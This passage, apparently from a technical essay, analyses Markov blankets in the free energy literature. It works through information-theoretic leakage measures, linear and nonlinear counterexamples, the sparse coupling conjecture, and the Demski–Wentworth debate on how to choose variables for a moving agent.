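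Parr and colleagues simulate three variables, one internal, one external and one for the blanket. All three start at known values and drift back towards a steady state that has a Markov blanket. On the way, the internal and external variables become dependent given the blanket, and this dependence then dies out. They propose to measure how long a memory lasts by how long the dependence, measured as conditional mutual information, stays above zero.

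The reply shows that a system whose steady state has a blanket can still remember a particular observation for a while. But it doesn't show that every system with a memory has such a steady state, and a slightly modified version of the cellar example does not. In this version, the outside bit has a 1% chance at each step of being replaced by a new coin toss. The sensor shows the bit at one step in ten, at random, and the memory keeps the last value shown. The effect of the starting point fades, and the system settles into a single steady state. In that state, when the sensor is blank, the memory matches the outside bit about 95% of the time. I(V;E|P,A) is then about 0.64 bits on average, while infiltration and exfiltration are still zero. The dependence persists because new observations replace old memories as fast as they go out of date. Virgo's objection therefore still holds, at least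 for systems that keep learning about a slowly changing world.

### Comparing whole histories

In both memory examples, the problem disappears once the observer knows the boundary's whole history. That history includes the moments when the sensor showed the bit, so it accounts for everything the memory and the outside have in common. Virgo and colleagues recommend conditioning on this sensorimotor history and report that, under mild assumptions, internal and external states are then independent.

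It's easiest to see why in a model with discrete steps. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, study how much energy an agent can extract from its environment. In each round, the agent sends an action and receives a percept, and both sides may have memories. The probability of a whole history is a product of starting probabilities and transition probabilities. Some factors contain only the agent's memory, the actions and the percepts, and the others contain only the environment's memory, the actions and the percepts. The probability therefore has the form

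p(V*,A*,P*,E*) = f(V*,A*,P*) × g(A*,P*,E*)

When A* and P* are fixed, f depends only on V* and g depends only on E*, so V* and E* are independent. The result doesn't require a steady state and holds for any amount of memory on either side.

Friston and colleagues reach the corresponding result in continuous time. In their equations, the rates of change of V and A depend only on V, A and P, while those of P and E depend only on A, P and E. This is sparse coupling, in which internal and external states never act on each other directly. Independent noise acts on each of the four parts. Given the initial states and the boundary's path, the external path then provides no further information about the internal path. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) also bases the independence of paths on sparse coupling.

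Moving to paths changes the theory as well as the independence condition. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) emphasises that the path-based version needs no steady state but describes systems very differently. The path-based version centres on expected free energy, which, unlike the older version's variational free energy, is not an upper bound on how improbable the system's states are. A proponent who answers the memory objection by switching to paths therefore can't assume the older version's results still hold.

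The result also varies with the log's starting point. If the log of the house with the cellar begins only after the sensor has gone blank, the boundary's recorded history is blank throughout, and I(V*;E*|P*,A*) is 1 bit. The same happens to a thermostat with a preset target if its log begins on the day of delivery. An observer can remove this dependence between the two sides by also conditioning on the initial states, as the path-based papers do, but the test then leaves out whatever they already shared at the start.

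The whole-history condition can hold even when there is a leak. In the coin system, the probe eventually shows every toss, including those that have already reached the memory through the side channel. An observer with the probe's full history therefore knows every toss except the last, which hasn't yet affected anything. So V* and E* are independent given the boundary's history, even when q is 1 and the infiltration is 1 bit per step. This observer can use later probe readings to explain what the memory contained earlier, which an observer predicting one step ahead can't do.

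This example works only if the boundary makes no errors. If the probe misreports the toss 10% of the time and the switch misreports the memory 10% of the time, their histories no longer determine each toss. With q still at 1, the whole-history test then shows about 0.26 bits of dependence per step, compared with 1 bit of infiltration.

Friston and colleagues state that internal and external paths are independent if and only if neither side's rate of change depends on the other side's state, and they treat this as necessary and sufficient for a thing to exist. The "only if" part isn't true in general, as the coin system with an error-free boundary shows, but it is plausible for their equations, where noise affects every variable.

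In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts the derivations of critics who found the same-time condition rare among linear systems. He conjectures that independence of paths is the general case and that the usual Markov blanket, which requires independence at a single moment, is a special case of it. This can't be right for all systems, because with a 10% error rate in the probe and the switch, the coin system still passes the same-time test but fails the whole-history test, and the system that remembers the cellar does the reverse. The conjecture could hold for systems with sparse coupling and independent noise, which are the ones the free energy principle is about.

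### Noise that reaches both sides at once

Zero infiltration and zero exfiltration don't guarantee independence over a whole history, because they don't account for noise that affects both sides in the same step. Suppose a voltage spike occurs between each pair of log entries with probability one half, and the thermostat's memory and a clock elsewhere in the house both record whether it occurred. Neither device's present state helps predict the other's next state, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. But the memory and the clock always agree, so the same-time condition fails by 1 bit and the whole-history condition fails by 1 bit per step.

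If the log recorded the spike as part of E one step before the spike reached the memory, its effect on the memory would count as infiltration. The one-step condition does not detect this effect because the spike begins and ends between two log entries. Shared noise can therefore be a sign that the time step is too long.

Critch's causal diagram requires more independence than his two formulas, infiltration and exfiltration. The diagram has no arrows between variables at the same step, so the next states of the two sides must be independent once the complete present state is fixed. The formulas test only for the absence of four arrows from one step to the next. Fagan rules out shared noise with an additional equation, in which the probability of the next joint state is the product of one factor for the agent and one for the environment.

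The cost of ignoring shared noise can be added to the error calculation for decision rules. Let r be a decision rule for the inside and s a situation rule for the outside. Someone who describes the world with these two separate rules assigns the probability r × s to the next state. Writing W for the complete present state (V,A,P,E), the average KL error of this description is the expected value of

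log₂ [ p(V′,A′,P′,E′ | W) / (r × s) ]

Multiplying and dividing by p(V′,A′ | W) and p(P′,E′ | W) splits the logarithm into three parts:

log₂ [ p(V′,A′,P′,E′ | W) / (p(V′,A′ | W) p(P′,E′ | W)) ] + log₂ [ p(V′,A′ | W) / r ] + log₂ [ p(P′,E′ | W) / s ]

The expected value of the part that contains neither rule is I((V′,A′);(P′,E′)|V,A,P,E), the information that the two sides' next states share beyond what the present explains. The other two parts are the errors of the two rules, whose minimums are infiltration and exfiltration. With the best possible rules,

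total misfit = infiltration + exfiltration + I((V′,A′);(P′,E′)|V,A,P,E)

In the voltage example, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1 bit. In the original coin system with q = 0.1, they are 0.052, 0 and 0 bits.

These terms also limit how dependent the two sides can become over a whole history:

I(V*;E*|P*,A*) ≤ I(V₀;E₀|P₀,A₀) + the sum of the total misfit over all steps

The subscript 0 marks the first moment. The inequality follows from comparing the real world with an imaginary one that starts with V and E independent given the boundary and then follows the two best rules exactly. In the imaginary world, V* and E* are independent given the boundary's history. The right side is the KL divergence between the real world and this imaginary one. The left side is the smallest KL divergence between the real world and any world with that independence, so it can't be larger. For example, if a system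 starts out independent of its surroundings and has a total misfit of 0.001 bits per step, then after 1,000 steps the two histories share at most 1 bit beyond what the boundary explains. The reverse doesn't hold, since the coin system can leak 1 bit at every step with no dependence in its whole history.

Rosas and colleagues arrive at the same shared-noise term from another starting point. They measure how far a system is from one in which the two sides don't affect each other, and split that distance into the shared term and the information that flows each way across the boundary. They suggest that the shared term can come from sampling too seldom, or from dynamics that belong to the two sides jointly. They conclude that if the shared term is large, the perception-action loop describes the system poorly, even though a formal boundary still exists.

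### Systems without a separate sensor

The flows across the boundary in that calculation are transfer entropies. The transfer entropy from a process X to a process Y is how much X's past improves a prediction of Y's next value when Y's past is already known. Infiltration is closely related to the transfer entropy from the outside world to V and A, but it conditions on the sensory state and uses only present values.

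Conditioning on P separates the legitimate route from the leak. Everything outside V and A, including the sensor, supplies a total amount of information about their next values, which divides as follows:

I((V′,A′);(P,E)|V,A) = I((V′,A′);P|V,A) + infiltration

In the coin system with q = 0.1, the total is 0.76 bits per step, of which 0.71 come through the probe and 0.05 are infiltration. An analyst who computed only the total couldn't tell whether it came from a good sensor or a bad boundary.

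Infiltration can be larger than a transfer entropy computed from the full past, because it uses only present values. Suppose the outside world alternates between two fixed random bits and writes the current one directly into the memory, while the sensor stays blank. The memory's present value doesn't reveal the other bit, so infiltration is 1 bit at every step. After two steps, the memory's past values are enough to predict all its later ones, so the transfer entropy falls to zero. Infiltration seems the better guide here, because the outside is still setting the memory. However, infiltration can also miss this influence. If the outside keeps writing the same random bit, infiltration is zero after the first step, because the memory's present value already predicts the next.

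Informational closure, which Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2006, dispenses with the separate sensor. A system S is closed if

I(S′;E|S) = 0

so that the outside world adds nothing to a prediction of the system's next state from its present one. If S consists of V and A, the sensor belongs to the outside, and the measure is the total in the equation above. If S also includes P, every new sensor reading that the system couldn't have predicted counts as a departure from closure. In the coin system with no side channel at all, the measure is 1 bit per step on either choice. Closure treats perception and leakage alike, so it can't replace infiltration as a test of a boundary that is supposed to have a sensor.

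A stone in a vacuum may be informationally closed only because it has nothing to do with its surroundings. Closure is non-trivial if the system still has information about the outside. The system that remembers the cellar is a simple example once its sensor has gone blank, since its memory and the house share 1 bit and its next state depends only on its present one. The same-time condition excludes this system because of the shared information, which non-trivial closure requires. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) examines the idea for a process that learns an unknown distribution from repeated random data.

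A sensor can always be defined for a system described without one. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, begin with only an agent's memory and an environment that influence each other. They group two environment states together if, for every current value of the memory, both states give the same probabilities for its next value. Each group counts as one sensor value. They define actions in the corresponding way and report that these sensors and actions capture all the influence between the memory and the environment. Causal blankets generalise this construction to processes in which the past also matters.

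A researcher can use this method to bring infiltration to zero in any such system. In the coin system with q = 0.1, the memory's next value is "heads" with probability 1, 0.9, 0.1 or 0, depending on the combination of probe reading and coin toss. Since all four probabilities differ, the constructed sensor has four values and contains the coin as well as the probe. The side channel still exists, but P is now defined to include it. Zero infiltration is therefore informative about a system's boundary only if the researcher has an independent reason for her choice of sensor.

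| Condition | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same-time condition | Dependence between inside and outside that the present boundary doesn't explain, including ordinary memory | Leaks whose outside source has since changed; the direction of influence |
| One-step condition (no infiltration or exfiltration) | Information that bypasses the sensor on the way in or the action on the way out | Noise that hits both sides in the same step; repeated leaks that bring nothing new |
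| No shared noise | Dependence that arises on both sides within one step | Leaks from the present state of one side to the next state of the other |
| Whole-history condition | Dependence that the boundary's full record doesn't explain, including shared noise | Leaks that the boundary's record also reveals, even if only later |
| No transfer entropy from the outside to V and A | Outside information that improves a prediction from the system's own past | The difference between sensing and leaking; leaks that the system's past already predicts |
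| Informational closure | Any new information that enters the system | The difference between sensing and leaking; everything that flows outwards |

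## When local interactions produce the independence

Friston's case for Markov blankets in *Life as we know it* starts from physics. He reasoned that if only short-range forces act between the parts of a large system, distant parts can affect each other only through the parts in between, so they should be independent given the state of those parts. For example, the inside of a cell and the fluid around it meet only at the membrane. If this reasoning were right, local interaction alone would produce statistical boundaries, and nearly everything in nature would have one.

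The argument's premise is sparse coupling, which means that internal and external states never act on each other directly. If the noise is also independent and no boundary variable responds directly to both sides, the two sides are independent given the boundary's whole history and the starting states. But Friston concluded that they are independent given the boundary's state at the same time, and a three-variable counterexample shows that this doesn't follow.

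### A chain of three variables

Let η be an external variable, b a boundary variable and μ an internal variable. Each decays towards zero at rate 1 (unit damping) and receives its own independent noise. The noise is strong enough that a variable left alone would settle at a variance of 1 (unit diffusion, D = I). η drives b, and b drives μ, both with strength 1:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = −b + η + noise

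dμ/dt = −μ + b + noise

η can reach μ only through b, as the argument from short-range forces requires. The coefficients form a matrix J, whose entry in row u and column v gives the effect of v on the rate of change of u. In the steady state, the covariance matrix Σ solves the Lyapunov equation

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2D = 0

which says that no variance or covariance is changing any more. Solving it one entry at a time gives a variance of 1 for η and 3/2 for b. The covariance is 1/2 between η and b, 7/8 between b and μ, and 1/4 between η and μ. Because the system is linear and its noise Gaussian, the steady state is Gaussian too, and η and μ are independent given b exactly when their conditional covariance is zero. It is

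Cov(η,μ|b) = 1/4 − (1/2)(7/8)/(3/2) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

The partial correlation, the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1, is about −0.039. For Gaussian variables with partial correlation ρ, the conditional mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so I(μ;η|b) is about 0.0011 bits.

The dependence is small here but grows quickly with the coupling. If both couplings have strength c, the conditional covariance is −c⁴/(16 + 8c²).

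| Strength of both couplings, c | Partial correlation of η and μ given b | I(μ;η\|b) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | −0.039 | 0.0011 |
| 2 | −0.21 | 0.034 |
| very large | approaches −0.58 | approaches 0.29 |

The dependence comes from b's past. Because μ responds to b with a delay, its present value is a running average of earlier values of b, plus noise. Suppose we know the present value of b and then learn that η is high. A high η pushes b upwards, so b has probably been rising and was lower a moment ago than we would otherwise have guessed. μ still reflects those lower values, so we lower our estimate of μ, which is why the correlation is negative.

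The same reasoning gives the exact number. Given b now, the covariance between η now and b at a time τ earlier is −τe^(−τ)/6. μ weights that earlier value of b by e^(−τ). Adding up the contributions from all earlier times gives

−(1/6) ∫ τe^(−2τ) dτ = −(1/6)(1/4) = −1/24

So the whole dependence runs through earlier values of b that its present value doesn't reveal. Nothing has bypassed the boundary.

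*Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) shows how general this failure is. It examines which independences hold in every steady state with a given pattern of couplings, provided that each variable has its own noise. The method links two variables whenever some variable influences both, directly or through others, with each variable counted as influencing itself. If the internal, boundary and external variables make up the whole system, the pattern guarantees independence given the boundary only when no series of links joins the inside to the outside. A boundary that carries any signal from one side to the other creates such a series. Sparse coupling therefore never guarantees the same-time condition for a system with a working sensor.

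In Pearl's causal graphs, by contrast, the middle of a chain always screens off its ends. Pearl's rule still holds in the three-variable system's graph when it is unrolled over time, but there the values of b at earlier moments screen μ from η.

### Coupling in both directions

If b acts back on η, and μ on b, with all four couplings at strength 0.5, the conditional covariance of η and μ given b is exactly zero, and the argument from short-range forces works in this case.

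With all four couplings, the conditional covariance of η and μ given b is zero because two opposite effects cancel. First, b drives both η and μ, and a common cause whose past is unknown makes them positively dependent. With only these two couplings, the conditional covariance would be 1/16. Second, η and μ both drive b, which makes b a collider, and conditioning on a collider makes its causes negatively dependent if both push it the same way. With only those two couplings, the conditional covariance would be −1/20.

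The cancellation occurs because a system with symmetric couplings and equal noise satisfies detailed balance, which means that in the steady state every transition happens as often as its reverse. A film of the system therefore looks the same when run backwards. In the one-way chain, η tends to move first, then b, then μ, so the reversed film would show effects before their causes. Physicists describe this as a circulating, or solenoidal, flow, in which individual states keep moving around the overall distribution in a preferred direction while the distribution itself stays the same.

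With detailed balance, the steady state has the form p ∝ exp(−energy). In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) explain why this form produces conditional independence when the inside and outside each interact only with the boundary. The energy is then the sum of one term for the inside and boundary and another for the boundary and outside. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the distribution splits into two factors, and the inside and outside are independent given the boundary. Friston's original argument is therefore sound for systems at thermodynamic equilibrium.

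Living things and running computers, however, are not at equilibrium. The symmetric example also has no sensor or action in the usual sense, because both sides set b equally, whereas the inside is not supposed to set a sensory state directly.

### The condition on the circulating flow

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, give the general relation between coupling and independence. For linear systems it is

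J = ΩH

J is the coupling matrix from above. H is the Hessian, or curvature, of −log p, where p is the steady-state distribution. In a Gaussian steady state, H is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a zero in row u and column v means that u and v are independent given all the other variables. The matrix Ω = Q − Γ converts between H and J. Γ holds the strength of the noise, and Q describes the circulating flow. Q is antisymmetric, so its entry from u to v is the negative of its entry from v to u.

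Sparse coupling puts zeros in J, while the same-time condition needs zeros in H. If Q is zero and each variable has its own noise, Ω is diagonal, so the zeros are in the same places. Otherwise each entry of J mixes several entries of H. For a single external variable with unit noise, the absence of any effect of μ on η implies

H_ημ = the sum of Q_ηi H_iμ over every variable i other than η

The same-time condition therefore holds only if this sum is zero. In the one-way chain, the sum has two terms, 24/109 for b and −20/109 for μ. They add up to 4/109, which corresponds to the conditional covariance of −1/24. The term for μ isn't zero because Q contains a circulating flow between η and μ, even though neither acts on the other directly.

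Circulation can make the entry of H between the internal and external variables nonzero, but it does not always do so. Suppose four variables drive each other in a circle, from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external. They circulate constantly, yet that entry is exactly zero if all four couplings have the same strength below 1 and damping and noise are equal. The blanket generally disappears once the couplings are unequal, so it depends on their strengths happening to match as well as on which variables are coupled.

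### Two definitions and the replies to their critics

The free energy literature defined the Markov blanket in two ways before anyone had worked out how they were related. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that Friston's 2013 paper specifies which variables may act on which, whereas later papers specify independence in the steady state. They prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

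Their first counterexample has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, each with unit damping. The four couplings that would bypass the boundary are absent, and every other coupling has strength −2/3. In the steady state, the entry of H between the internal and external variables is −12/85, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.15. The dependence is about 0.017 bits, about 15 times as large as in the chain with couplings of 1.

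The second counterexample satisfies the same-time condition even though its boundary leaks. The permitted couplings are all −1/2, and four forbidden ones, including those between the internal and external variables, are about −0.08. Biehl and colleagues chose this value by solving a fifth-degree equation so that the effects cancel. This makes the example more artificial than the coin system, which also leaks and satisfies the condition.

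Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, concede that neither definition generally implies the other. They answer that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and admit that the early papers didn't make this explicit. They then propose that the dynamics of such a system must have no circulating flow between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They also require active states to be independent of external states, and sensory states to be independent of internal states, in each case given all the other states.

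These restrictions produce a blanket, but they exclude many ordinary systems. With one variable of each kind and equal noise, multiplying out the matrices shows that the sensor must affect the action exactly as strongly as the action affects the sensor. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because the probe's reading controls the switch, but the switch affects the probe almost entirely through the heater and the room. More generally, a linear system with these four variables and the usual sparse coupling has twelve adjustable rates, and the proposed form leaves nine free.

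An even stricter version forbids circulating flow between any two of the four kinds of state. Biehl and colleagues show that, when this is combined with sparse coupling, sensory states can't act directly on internal states, and active states can't act directly on external ones. The four parts then form a row, external–sensory–active–internal, and it is doubtful whether the names of the middle two still fit. Friston and colleagues think this arrangement may occur everywhere that coupling is short-range. Their example is a bacterium, with its surface as the sensory state and the protein filaments just beneath it as the active state. This is plausible as anatomy, but it doesn't explain why the couplings between neighbouring layers should be balanced in the way the mathematics requires.

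The reply therefore narrows the scope of the free energy principle so that the counterexamples no longer apply. It does not restore the argument that short-range interactions produce blankets, because a system must now have a blanket before the theory applies to it.

### How a sensor and an action create dependence

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine how restrictive the extra conditions are in practice. They study linear systems with weak couplings, which can be solved by a series expansion. They write J as −I + C, where C contains the couplings between variables, and calculate H to first order in C and then to second order.

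To first order, sparse coupling does give a blanket. The second-order term is where it fails. With unit noise and one variable of each kind, it is

H_ημ ≈ −¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

Here C_ηs is the effect of the sensory state on the external state, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Each product describes a common cause. The first is non-zero if the sensory state affects both the external and internal states, and the second is non-zero if the active state affects both.

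In the symmetric three-variable system, the effect of a collider cancelled the dependence created by the common cause. The usual definition of sensory and active states rules out this cancellation. It separates the two by barring internal states from acting on sensory states and external states from acting on active ones, so no boundary variable can be a direct effect of both sides.

The second-order term vanishes if the sensory state acts only inwards and the active state only outwards, as in the circle of four variables, or if the two products cancel. Aguilera and colleagues find that stronger couplings generally destroy the blanket even in the circle, and they conclude that exact blankets emerge only for particular combinations of parameters. The further requirement that no circulating flow cross between the four parts is even harder to meet because it requires the couplings between parts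 to be symmetric. Aguilera and colleagues consider this unrealistic for organisms, which depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings.

The analysis is less damaging to approximate blankets. If all the couplings in the formula are 0.1, H_ημ is about −0.005 and the dependence is roughly 0.00002 bits, which an engineer with a finite log would probably never detect. Weak coupling gives a good approximation to independence, but the boundary then passes little information in either direction, so a system that senses accurately and acts forcefully can't rely on this approximation.

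### Tests on two nonlinear systems

Proponents replied that linear systems are too simple to represent living ones, which are nonlinear and far from equilibrium. In a 2022 study, Aguilera and colleagues therefore tested two standard nonlinear models by calculating I(μ;η|b). Conor Heins co-wrote both this study and the reply to the linear analysis.

The first model consists of two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. One variable from each system acts on its counterpart in the other, and these two variables form the proposed blanket. In an earlier paper, Friston, Heins and others found a blanket in this model after approximating its steady state with a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian keeps only means and covariances, so it can miss more complicated dependence.

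Aguilera and colleagues simulated 10 million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the joint distribution with a histogram of 25 bins for each of the six variables. The conditional mutual information was clearly above zero with the coupling parameter at 0.5 and close to zero with the coupling switched off. They note that the earlier paper claimed a blanket only for the Gaussian approximation.

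The histogram has about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories, and sparse samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. The uncoupled comparison suggests the inflation was modest, but it could have differed in the coupled system, whose states may be spread differently over the cells.

The second model avoids this problem because its probabilities can be calculated exactly. It is a kinetic Ising model with six units, called spins, that each take the value +1 or −1. One spin updates at a time, with a probability that depends on the spins connected to it. Internal and external spins connect only through boundary spins. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of random couplings (connection strengths) for each setting and varied the temperature, which controls how random the updates are.

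When all connected spins had the same coupling, the system reached equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was exactly zero. When the couplings were random, so that one spin could affect another more than the other affected it, the blanket disappeared. The study also measured entropy production, the KL divergence between the system's forward steps and the same steps in reverse. Systems with more entropy production tended to have more dependence across the boundary, especially near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

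This is strong evidence that nonlinearity does not restore the blanket. The result goes in the direction the linear theory would suggest, since detailed balance preserves the independence but departures from it do not. But both models have only six variables, and defenders of generic blankets have mostly argued about large systems.

### Large systems

*On Bayesian Mechanics* accepts that Markov blankets may be rare in small systems but maintains that they are ubiquitous in large ones. Under its sparse coupling conjecture, every sufficiently large, sparsely coupled, random dynamical system has a Markov blanket.

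Heins and Da Costa state the conjecture in a more demanding form. If either of two variables fails to act on the other, the two should be independent given all the rest. In symbols,

J_uv J_vu = 0 implies H_uv = 0

The one-way chain contradicts this as a general rule. At least one direction of influence is missing between every pair of its variables, so the rule would make all three independent, but η and b have a covariance of 1/2. A one-way chain of a thousand variables contradicts the rule in the same way, so the rule can fail in large systems too. Heins and Da Costa derive the implication only under extra conditions, including the restricted form of circulating flow that Friston and colleagues proposed. For nonlinear systems, Heins and Da Costa also require the flow between two states to depend on those two states alone. They suggest that this condition may be natural where interactions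 are local.

Their argument for high dimensions concerns the sum that determines whether H_ημ is zero. If interactions are local, they reason, both Q and H contain mostly zeros. The non-zero entries of two sparse lists rarely fall in the same places, so the sum of their products is usually zero, and a zero sum becomes more likely as the lists grow longer.

This argument has two problems. First, the sparsity of H is itself an assumption about conditional independence, which the argument is supposed to explain. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether the assumption is fair depends on what one expects real systems to be like. Second, a blanket requires the sum to vanish for every pair of internal and external variables at once. Suppose a system has 1,000 variables, 300 of them internal and 300 external, and each list has five non-zero entries in random places. Any one pair of lists overlaps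 only about 2.5% of the time, but there are 90,000 pairs, so more than 2,000 of them will overlap and the blanket will not hold, even though most entries vanish.

Adding variables can increase the dependence. A thousand separate copies of the one-way chain make a system of 3,000 variables, each receiving input from at most one other. Each copy still has a dependence of 0.0011 bits, and because the copies are independent, the total is about 1.1 bits. A theorem about large systems therefore also needs an assumption about how the couplings change as the system grows.

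Sakthivadivel's work on "weak" Markov blankets is the most ambitious attempt to supply such a theorem. *On Bayesian Mechanics* credits him with proving that many coupled random dynamical systems have the blanket property with probability one once they are large enough. This seems to conflict with the result for linear systems, where each entry of H is a ratio of polynomials in the coupling rates. The theorem of Boege and colleagues implies that, for a boundary that carries a signal, at least one entry between inside and outside is nonzero for some choice of rates. That entry can then be zero only on a set of rates with measure zero. If the pattern of couplings is fixed and their strengths are drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability of an exact blanket is therefore zero, however many variables there are.

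Both results can be true if a weak blanket allows some dependence that fades in the limit, or if the random systems come from a class in which inside and outside tend to become disconnected. Neither case would support the original claim that a working boundary with local interactions makes inside and outside exactly independent at each moment.

### Paths and approximate blankets

Sakthivadivel's other reply is to move from states to paths. In his comment on the linear analysis, he expects this to remove both the steady-state distribution and the difficulties with circulating flow. He adds that linear systems aren't interesting for the free energy principle anyway, since on average they settle to a fixed point.

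In the one-way chain, η and μ are independent given b's whole path, because η affects μ only through b. This requires no symmetry or balance between couplings. In general, the path version of Friston's argument requires sparse coupling, independent noise and a boundary in which no variable responds directly to both sides. The symmetric three-variable system passes the same-time test but doesn't meet this last requirement. Its b is a collider, directly affected by both η and μ, so the two remain dependent given b's whole path.

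The path version is also harder to use. A biologist who must destroy cells to measure them gets one snapshot per cell and never observes a path. Boege and colleagues mention this kind of data as a reason for studying steady states. Even an engineer with a complete log would have to condition on thousands of past boundary values.

Observers with only snapshots can only hope that the same-time dependence is small, and a thicker boundary can make it smaller. If a second boundary variable is added to the one-way chain, so that η drives b₁, b₁ drives b₂ and b₂ drives μ, all with strength 1, the dependence given the boundary falls from 0.0011 bits with one boundary variable to 0.00012 bits with two. The second variable preserves part of the first one's past, so less of the old information remains hidden. This fits the intuition that, when forces are short-range, separation in space should bring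 some statistical separation.

It is reasonable to expect approximate blankets where couplings are weak, nearly symmetric or spread over several layers. Exact blankets at a single moment are generic for systems at equilibrium, but not for systems that sense and act away from equilibrium. The departure from independence has to be measured for each system. Finding only a small dependence between each pair of variables isn't enough to establish approximate independence, because small dependences can add up across a large boundary.

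## Choosing the variables and the probability distribution

Anyone who measures the dependence across a boundary first has to choose variables to describe the inside, the boundary and the outside, and assign a probability to each possible history of the world. Two engineers can study the same house with the same instruments, choose differently, and report different amounts of dependence without either making a mistake. We can learn about the house from their results only if there are good reasons to prefer one choice to another.

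### An agent that moves

The variables for a thermostat seem easy to choose because a thermostat stays in one place. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, that choosing the variables is impossible for almost anything that moves.

The argument starts from a causal graph of the physical world in which each node is the content of a small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is easy to draw around an object that stands still or drifts at a known speed, because the regions it will occupy form a tube through space and time. But a cat that walks towards a noise will occupy different regions depending on where the noise comes from. A blanket drawn around one path will miss the cat when it takes another, and a blanket drawn around every region the cat might reach will also enclose carpet, furniture and mice. So when an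 agent's path depends on what it meets, no fixed set of nodes contains the whole agent and nothing else.

Demski considers it a mathematical error to wait to see where the cat goes and then draw the blanket, because a blanket is a property of the probabilities before anyone knows the values. For someone who knows all the values, every variable is trivially independent of every other, so any set of nodes is a blanket. The only alternative he saw was to give the graph one node for each moment of the agent's existence, wherever the agent is at the time. But then the modeller starts from a description that already contains agents, and she no longer needs a blanket to find them.

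A fixed region of space can be a very poor choice of system. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner stands in the middle of three squares with one random bit in its memory. It will move left if its sensor shows that a lamp is on and right otherwise, and the lamp is on half the time. An engineer chooses the left square as her system. The square is empty now and has no sensor or switch of its own. At the next step it will still be empty with probability 1/2, or it will contain a robot that remembers 0 or a robot that remembers 1, with probability 1/4 each. This is 1.5 bits of uncertainty, all of which is removed by knowing the present state of the other squares, so she measures 1.5 bits of infiltration. If she instead chooses the robot's memory, sensor and wheels as her variables, wherever they are, the infiltration is zero, because the memory keeps its bit and the sensor's reading determines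 which way the wheels turn.

### Variables that follow the agent

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Demski that a blanket doesn't have to be a set of nodes in the original graph, which he calls a "structural" Markov blanket. For the boundary of an agent, he thinks any random variable should qualify if conditioning on it makes one group of variables independent of another. Demski's examples of such variables are the temperature of the skin and the light falling on it, wherever the skin is. These are complicated functions of the whole physical state, and Critch's definition also uses functions of this kind. Demski accepted the reply and added a note to his post saying that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

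Wentworth then gave the reply he had expected Demski to make. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which functions form its blanket, and if we do know them, we are already conditioning on the agent's location. He concluded that agents do have Markov blankets but that the simplest formulation leaves out something about where the agent is. Demski disagreed, and he seems to be right. A doctor who doesn't know where a patient is can still know that everything the patient learns comes through the patient's sense organs.

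Conditioning on an agent's location can also make its internal and external states dependent, because the location is often a collider. If the vacuum cleaner moves left when its memory bit matches the lamp and right when it doesn't, the memory and the lamp share 1 bit of information conditional on where it went. Also conditioning on what the sensor showed before the move removes this dependence, so the location can't replace the sensor reading as a conditioning variable.

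The more serious problem with Wentworth's reply is that it may not preserve causal direction. Demski's post was aimed mainly at Critch, who needs some of the boundary's variables to count as input and others as output. The arrows in a causal graph supply that direction, but variables defined afterwards as functions of the whole state do not necessarily inherit it. Demski reports that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by Wentworth's reply but thought it left open how much of the causal structure one could recover.

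Two isolated memory cells show how the choice of variables can go wrong. Each cell holds a random bit, x in the first and y in the second, and keeps it forever. The obvious division makes x the internal state and y the external state. But the external state could instead record whether the two bits match, with x still the internal state. Critch's scheme allows this because x and the new external state together determine x and y, and vice versa. The new external state is equally likely to take either value, is independent of x, and never changes. The two divisions therefore have the same probabilities, and every measure of leakage is zero for both.

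The two divisions differ when someone intervenes to flip the first cell's bit. Only the internal state changes under the obvious division, but under the other the external state changes too, because it depends on whether the two bits match. The engineer could not detect this difference by passive logging, since the logged bits never change. If each cell instead had a 10% chance of flipping spontaneously at each step, infiltration and exfiltration would still be zero for both divisions. But under the second division a flip of x would alter both sides at once, and the engineer would find 0.21 bits of shared noise per step.

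Variables that follow an agent can also make it unclear what an intervention is. "The brightness at the robot's sensor, wherever the robot is" increases if somebody switches on a lamp, and just as much if somebody carries the robot to the window. The second change also affects what the robot will bump into next, so there is no single answer to what would happen if it were brighter at the sensor. A participant in the discussion of Demski's post drew on the theory of causal abstraction to suggest using a high-level variable only if interventions on it correspond consistently to interventions on the underlying physical variables. This would restore the direction, but it would also rule out many of the variables that Wentworth's reply allowed.

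### How finely to describe the system

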